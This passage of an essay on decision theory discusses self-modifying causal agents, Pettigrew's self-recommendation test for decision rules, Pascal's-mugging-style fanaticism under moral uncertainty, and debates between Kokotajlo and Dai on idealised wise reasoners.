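
It therefore makes itself accept on Tuesday. The psychologist probably foresaw this on Friday and deposited nothing.

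| Design | Average from Tuesday's offer | Average from Wednesday's offer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| Accept on Tuesday, refuse on Wednesday | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Refuse both | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The same thing happens with the identical programs that must cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent about to meet its own copy will make itself cooperate if it can do so before the copying, and get 2. If its first chance comes after the copying, it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, leaves itself unchanged and gets 1.

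An opponent can exploit this if he has an old version of the agent. Suppose the researcher with the virus takes the trading program's original code, and the program can then install a patch that makes it refuse blackmail. If the program is certain that the researcher's copy would reject the patch, it expects him to release the virus whatever it does now. It would then lose $100 million without the patch and $150 million with it. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to avoid the patch.

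A defender of causal decision theory can reply that the agent makes no mistake on Sunday, since no design can change a deposit the psychologist has already made. This is correct by the causal standard, so letting the agent rewrite itself can't settle whether that standard is right. The choice of design also depends on the date more than it should. Causal reasoning alone could have led someone building the agent on Thursday to the design that refuses both offers, because neither prediction would have been made yet.

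### Theories that reject themselves

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, tests a decision theory by having an agent use it to choose a decision theory. The theory is self-recommending if it is among the permissible choices, and self-undermining if it isn't. He argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct, because a correct theory permits exactly what is rationally permissible, and it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory that always gets this right.

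Pettigrew prefers this test to money pumps. A money pump shows that an agent does badly in one specially designed series of trades, but a decision theory that does badly there may do well enough in other situations to compensate. We need a decision theory to weigh the failures against the successes, and using a rival theory would beg the question, so Pettigrew uses the theory being tested.

In his main comparison, the agent knows that it will choose between two options in a world that can be in one of two states, but it doesn't know what the options will be worth. Each of the four possible results has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent treats all combinations of these utilities as equally likely. For each combination, a decision theory picks an option, which yields some utility. Choosing a theory is therefore like choosing a gamble over all these results, and the agent can rank the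 theories as it would rank any other gambles.

Expected utility theory passes this test. It picks an option with the highest expected utility in every problem the agent might face, so no other theory can have a higher average expected utility across those problems.

Risk-weighted utility usually fails. Suppose r(p) = p², and the agent is equally likely to face either of two problems. In one, it gets 3 units whatever it does. In the other, it can have 1 unit for certain or toss a fair coin for 3 units or nothing. When it faces the coin toss, it values the toss at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and takes the certain unit. But if it chooses a rule before it knows which problem it will face, it values the rules at

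Take the certain unit: 1 + (½)² × 2 = 1.5

Toss the coin: (¾)² × 3 ≈ 1.69

The agent would rather follow a less cautious rule than its own. In advance, the coin toss only adds a one-in-four chance of getting nothing to an already uncertain prospect.

Pettigrew finds the same pattern across his larger range of problems. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 for the two states, an agent with r(p) = p² expects to do better with any exponent between 1.2 and 2. An agent with an exponent of 0.5, which favours risk, expects to do better with any exponent between 0.5 and 1.1, including 1, which gives ordinary expected utility. He tested exponents from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and only the agent with an exponent of 1 didn't expect to do better with a different one. However, the preferred change isn't always towards neutrality. When he varied the probabilities the agent assigned to different prices for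 a bet, the agent with an exponent of 2 sometimes preferred 2.1.

Most of the rules he tests for agents without precise probabilities fail too. Under one very permissive rule, an agent rejects an option only if its highest expected utility, over all the probabilities the agent takes seriously, is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative. By that standard, an agent that puts the probability of a state anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent must reject the rule itself, because the lowest average utility it could expect from treating the probability as 50 per cent is higher than the highest it could expect from the rule.

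Tarsney's rule, which rejects only options that are stochastically dominated, can run into similar trouble if the agent tosses a coin whenever the rule leaves both options open. Suppose it will face one of two problems, with equal probability:

| Problem | Narrow option (even chance of each) | Wide option (even chance of each) | Higher expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 or 5 | 0 or 6 | Narrow |
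| B | 1 or 2 | 0 or 6 | Wide |

Neither option dominates the other in either problem. An agent that tosses a coin is equally likely to end up with each of 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 6. One that maximises expected utility is equally likely to end up with each of 0, 0, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, which stochastically dominates the first set of outcomes. The agent must therefore reject tossing a coin, though it could keep Tarsney's rule and choose among the options it permits in some other way.

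Discounting has a different difficulty. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a million and must choose a rule before facing one of a thousand equally likely problems. One of them involves a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster, which the agent would take into account if it faced that problem. But when it chooses the rule, the chance of disaster is only one in ten million, so it ignores that chance and would choose a rule that overlooks the risk to save a cent.

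### What passing the test proves

A theory can pass the test for a bad reason. Pettigrew points out that a theory that permits every option also permits itself. Maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst case, passes too. Under any decision theory, the agent could face a problem where every option gives it nothing, and nothing worse can happen. All theories therefore have the same worst case, so maximin permits them all, including itself. For this reason, Pettigrew uses the test only to eliminate theories.

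Failing is stronger evidence, but a defender of risk-weighting can reply that the agent could apply r once, to a plan covering every problem it might face, and then keep to the plan. In the example above, it would toss the coin and no longer disagree with itself. But its choice would then depend on the 3 units it might have received in a problem it didn't face, much as the trustees' decision depended on the ancient Egyptians. Pettigrew also hasn't proved that every r other than r(p) = p fails, since he could calculate the results only for particular families of functions.

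Parfit would question the principle behind the test. He thinks a theory can be correct and still give someone good reason to become a person who doesn't follow it. In his example, a slave should make himself ignore threats, but Parfit denies that this makes ignoring them rational. This objection has less force in Pettigrew's examples, because nobody in them responds to the agent's disposition. A risk-weighted agent rejects its own rule even when no other agents exist.

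That isolation also limits how much passing the test supports expected utility theory. Pettigrew's proof covers a version of the theory in which the state of the world is independent of what the agent chooses, and he leaves the causal and evidential versions for later work. The causal agent that rewrote itself on Sunday shows what can happen when a psychologist responds to the agent's procedure.

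He also assumes that utilities are bounded, so the test doesn't help to decide whether to pay the mugger. A maximiser with unbounded utility would approve of its own willingness to pay. And if its possible losses were limited and it gave some positive probability to receiving a St Petersburg ticket whichever rule it followed, every rule would have infinite expected utility, so it would have no reason to prefer expected utility theory to a coin toss.

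### One per cent confidence in a reckless theory

An agent that is unsure which theory is right could treat this like any other uncertainty and average over the theories. Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent that does this must be reckless if it has any confidence at all in a reckless theory.

Suppose the agent is 99 per cent confident that lives stop counting at a billion, and 1 per cent confident that every life counts equally without limit. The value of paying the stranger who offers 10³⁰ lives is then

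10⁻²⁰ × (0.99 × 10⁹ + 0.01 × 10³⁰) ≈ 10⁸ lives

so the agent pays five dollars, or a millionth of a life, for a hundred million expected lives. Nearly all of that value comes from the theory it thinks is almost certainly false. Reducing its confidence in that theory to one in a quadrillion would still leave the offer worth $50.

Rescaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1 doesn't work here, because an unbounded function has no maximum to set to 1. The agent can instead give lives less weight under the unbounded theory, for example by dividing their number by 10²⁰, but this only works until the stranger adds seven zeros to his offer.

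Beckstead and Thomas's argument doesn't depend on any particular exchange rate between theories. They assume that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the agent does too. They also assume that the agent never goes against a unanimous verdict: if every theory it takes seriously says that A is at least as good as B, and one says that A is better, the agent prefers A. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function has the form

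u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions of the theories and every weight α is above zero. If any of those functions has no upper limit, then, except in special cases where the theories cancel out, neither does u.

This makes it hard to escape recklessness by arguing for bounded utility. Wilkinson's arguments may not be convincing, but few people who have read them could give his conclusion a probability of exactly zero. Beckstead and Thomas say that we could instead take the result as an objection to averaging. The agent could, for example, follow only the theory it has most confidence in. But an agent with 40 per cent confidence in one theory and 30 per cent in each of two others would then ignore the other two even when they agree.

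### Trimming the extremes

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) proposes gentler alternatives and illustrates them with a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. The robot can see one collapsed person in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. A utilitarian theory favours the left-hand room, where the robot would save two people in expectation. A duty-based theory favours the person it can see, and treats abandoning that person as an enormous wrong. The robot has 99 per cent confidence in the utilitarian theory and 1 per cent in the other.

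| | Left room | Right room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | Left |
| Theory of duty | −10,000 | −1,000 | Right |
| Average | −100.99 | −11.98 | Right |
| Average after trimming 10% from each end | about −1 | about −2 | Left |
| Median | −1 | −2 | Left |

To trim, the robot lists the theories' scores for an action from lowest to highest. It drops the lowest scores, from theories that together hold at most 10 per cent of its confidence, does the same with the highest, and averages the rest. To find the median, it takes the middle score, weighting each theory by the robot's confidence in it.

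Szabo and colleagues prove that when an agent averages theories' scores without trimming, theories in which it has arbitrarily little confidence can determine its choice if their scores are extreme enough. Trimming a fraction k from each end prevents this if the agent's combined confidence in those theories is k or less. Using the median prevents it if that combined confidence is below a half.

These rules stop the stranger because the agent gives the unlimited theory only 1 per cent of its confidence. But they also exclude risks that most people would want to consider. Under the median rule, an agent with 51 per cent confidence in a theory that slightly favours an action will take it, even if the other 49 per cent is in a theory on which the action is as bad as killing a million people. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem a serious drawback, and suggest moderate trimming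 as a compromise.

Trimming creates a threshold, however, much like the one for small probabilities. With 10 per cent trimming, an agent with 10 per cent confidence in the unlimited theory ignores it and keeps its five dollars. At 11 per cent, the agent can no longer ignore the theory, and it values the offer at about a billion lives. A mugger who knows the rule can use philosophical arguments to raise the agent's confidence in the theory instead of inflating his promise.

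The agent may also be unsure whether to average or take the median. If it has 1 per cent confidence in averaging and averages over the two methods, it still gives the stranger the money. If it takes the median of the two methods, it assumes that the median is the right method, which is what it was trying to decide.

### Deciding how to decide

Soares and Fallenstein, citing Skyrms, note that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. An agent therefore seems to need a procedure for choosing its procedure, another for choosing that one, and so on without end.

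For an ideal agent, a self-recommending theory stops this regress in one sense. An agent that starts with expected utility theory in Pettigrew's setting can use it to choose a theory, and again to choose how to choose, without ever having a reason to change. But an agent that starts with maximin never has to change either, and neither agent can learn which starting point is better by asking more questions of the same kind.

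A real agent also has to pay for each step. Suppose a careful analysis of some decision costs $10. It is worth $30 if the problem is complicated and nothing if it is simple, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. It can also pay $3 to find out in advance which kind of problem it has. Its expected gains are

Analyse at once: ½ × 30 − 10 = $5

Find out first: ½ × (30 − 10) − 3 = $7

Finding out first is better by $2. But making this comparison also takes effort, and if that effort costs more than $2, the agent would have done better to start the analysis at once. Checking whether the comparison is worth making requires another comparison, which also takes effort, so at some point the agent must act on a habit it hasn't examined.

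In ordinary life this does little harm, because further thought cannot gain the agent more than is at stake. The stranger's offer puts ten billion expected lives at stake. If a year of further thought has even a one-in-a-billion chance of correcting a mistaken choice, an unbounded maximiser values that year at ten lives, or $50 million. The same is true of the next year, so the agent may keep thinking for as long as the offer stands and it sees any chance of a mistake.

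Thinking takes time and computation, and in bargaining it can also be dangerous. *The Commitment Races problem* notes that others may be observing the agent's thoughts and acting on them. An agent can't calculate the best time to stop thinking without doing some of the thinking whose risks it is trying to assess.

### A wise person instead of a formula

People get by without solving this regress, which is one reason Kokotajlo suggests replacing the formula with an idealised wise person. He still hopes that a simple algorithm exists, but thinks that such a person, even unaided, might do better than the known decision theories. The person could also make copies of themselves to share the work. If we found a flaw in how the person decided, we could correct it and look for the next one without starting again.

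Kokotajlo adds that such a person could learn from history. In some cultures, people could swear oaths on their own initiative and lost a lot of status if they broke them. Others developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests cooperate without rewarding bullies. We have a record of how well these arrangements worked, including when people from different cultures met. That record is better evidence than anyone has about muggers with magical powers, and it gives his proposal an advantage in bargaining.

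The proposal is less helpful with tiny probabilities, because removing a person's faults requires a view about which traits are faults. Wilkinson thinks people who refuse a long shot at enormous value are misled by their intuitions, while Monton thinks people who accept it are mistaken. Each could start with the same wise person and correct that person's supposed faults until the two of them agreed. A naive maximiser that followed Kokotajlo's instructions would produce a wise person who paid the mugger.

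A process that revises its own rules might avoid fixing the answer in advance, but it needs a way to tell an improvement from a corruption. If it accepts every change that looks slightly better by its current rules, a long series of small changes, which an opponent could suggest, can lead to a result it would have rejected at the start, as the devil's offers did. If every change must also satisfy the original rules, the process can't correct a mistake in those rules. The causal agent had this problem because it judged every later design by the standard it held on Sunday.

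Dai has doubts about systems that learn from people because people are bad at resisting threats. He observes that many give in to empty threats of hell, that heroes in popular films give in all the time, and that governments quite often negotiate with terrorists. Most philosophers also seem drawn to taking the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Some of this is weak evidence, since a film hero who hands over the code to save a child, or a government that pays to free hostages, may be doing the right thing. Dai's stronger point is that future threats may be unlike any in human history, so people, and any system that relies on them, may handle those threats even worse.

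Kokotajlo agreed that people are bad at this, but replied that society exists and mostly functions. He also thought a system that learns from people, instead of deferring to them, could become better than they are. He shared Dai's worry about unfamiliar threats.

Dai saw two ways to do better. The first relies on AI safety researchers, who seem to have better intuitions about these problems and could steer systems towards learning from people like themselves. Anyone who disagrees with them about Newcomb's problem will see this as choosing teachers for the answers they give. The second is to work out how good philosophical reasoning works in general, so that a system could improve on the people it first learned from. But Dai noted that if decision theory has no simple and elegant solution, a simple and elegant account of philosophical reasoning becomes much less likely too.
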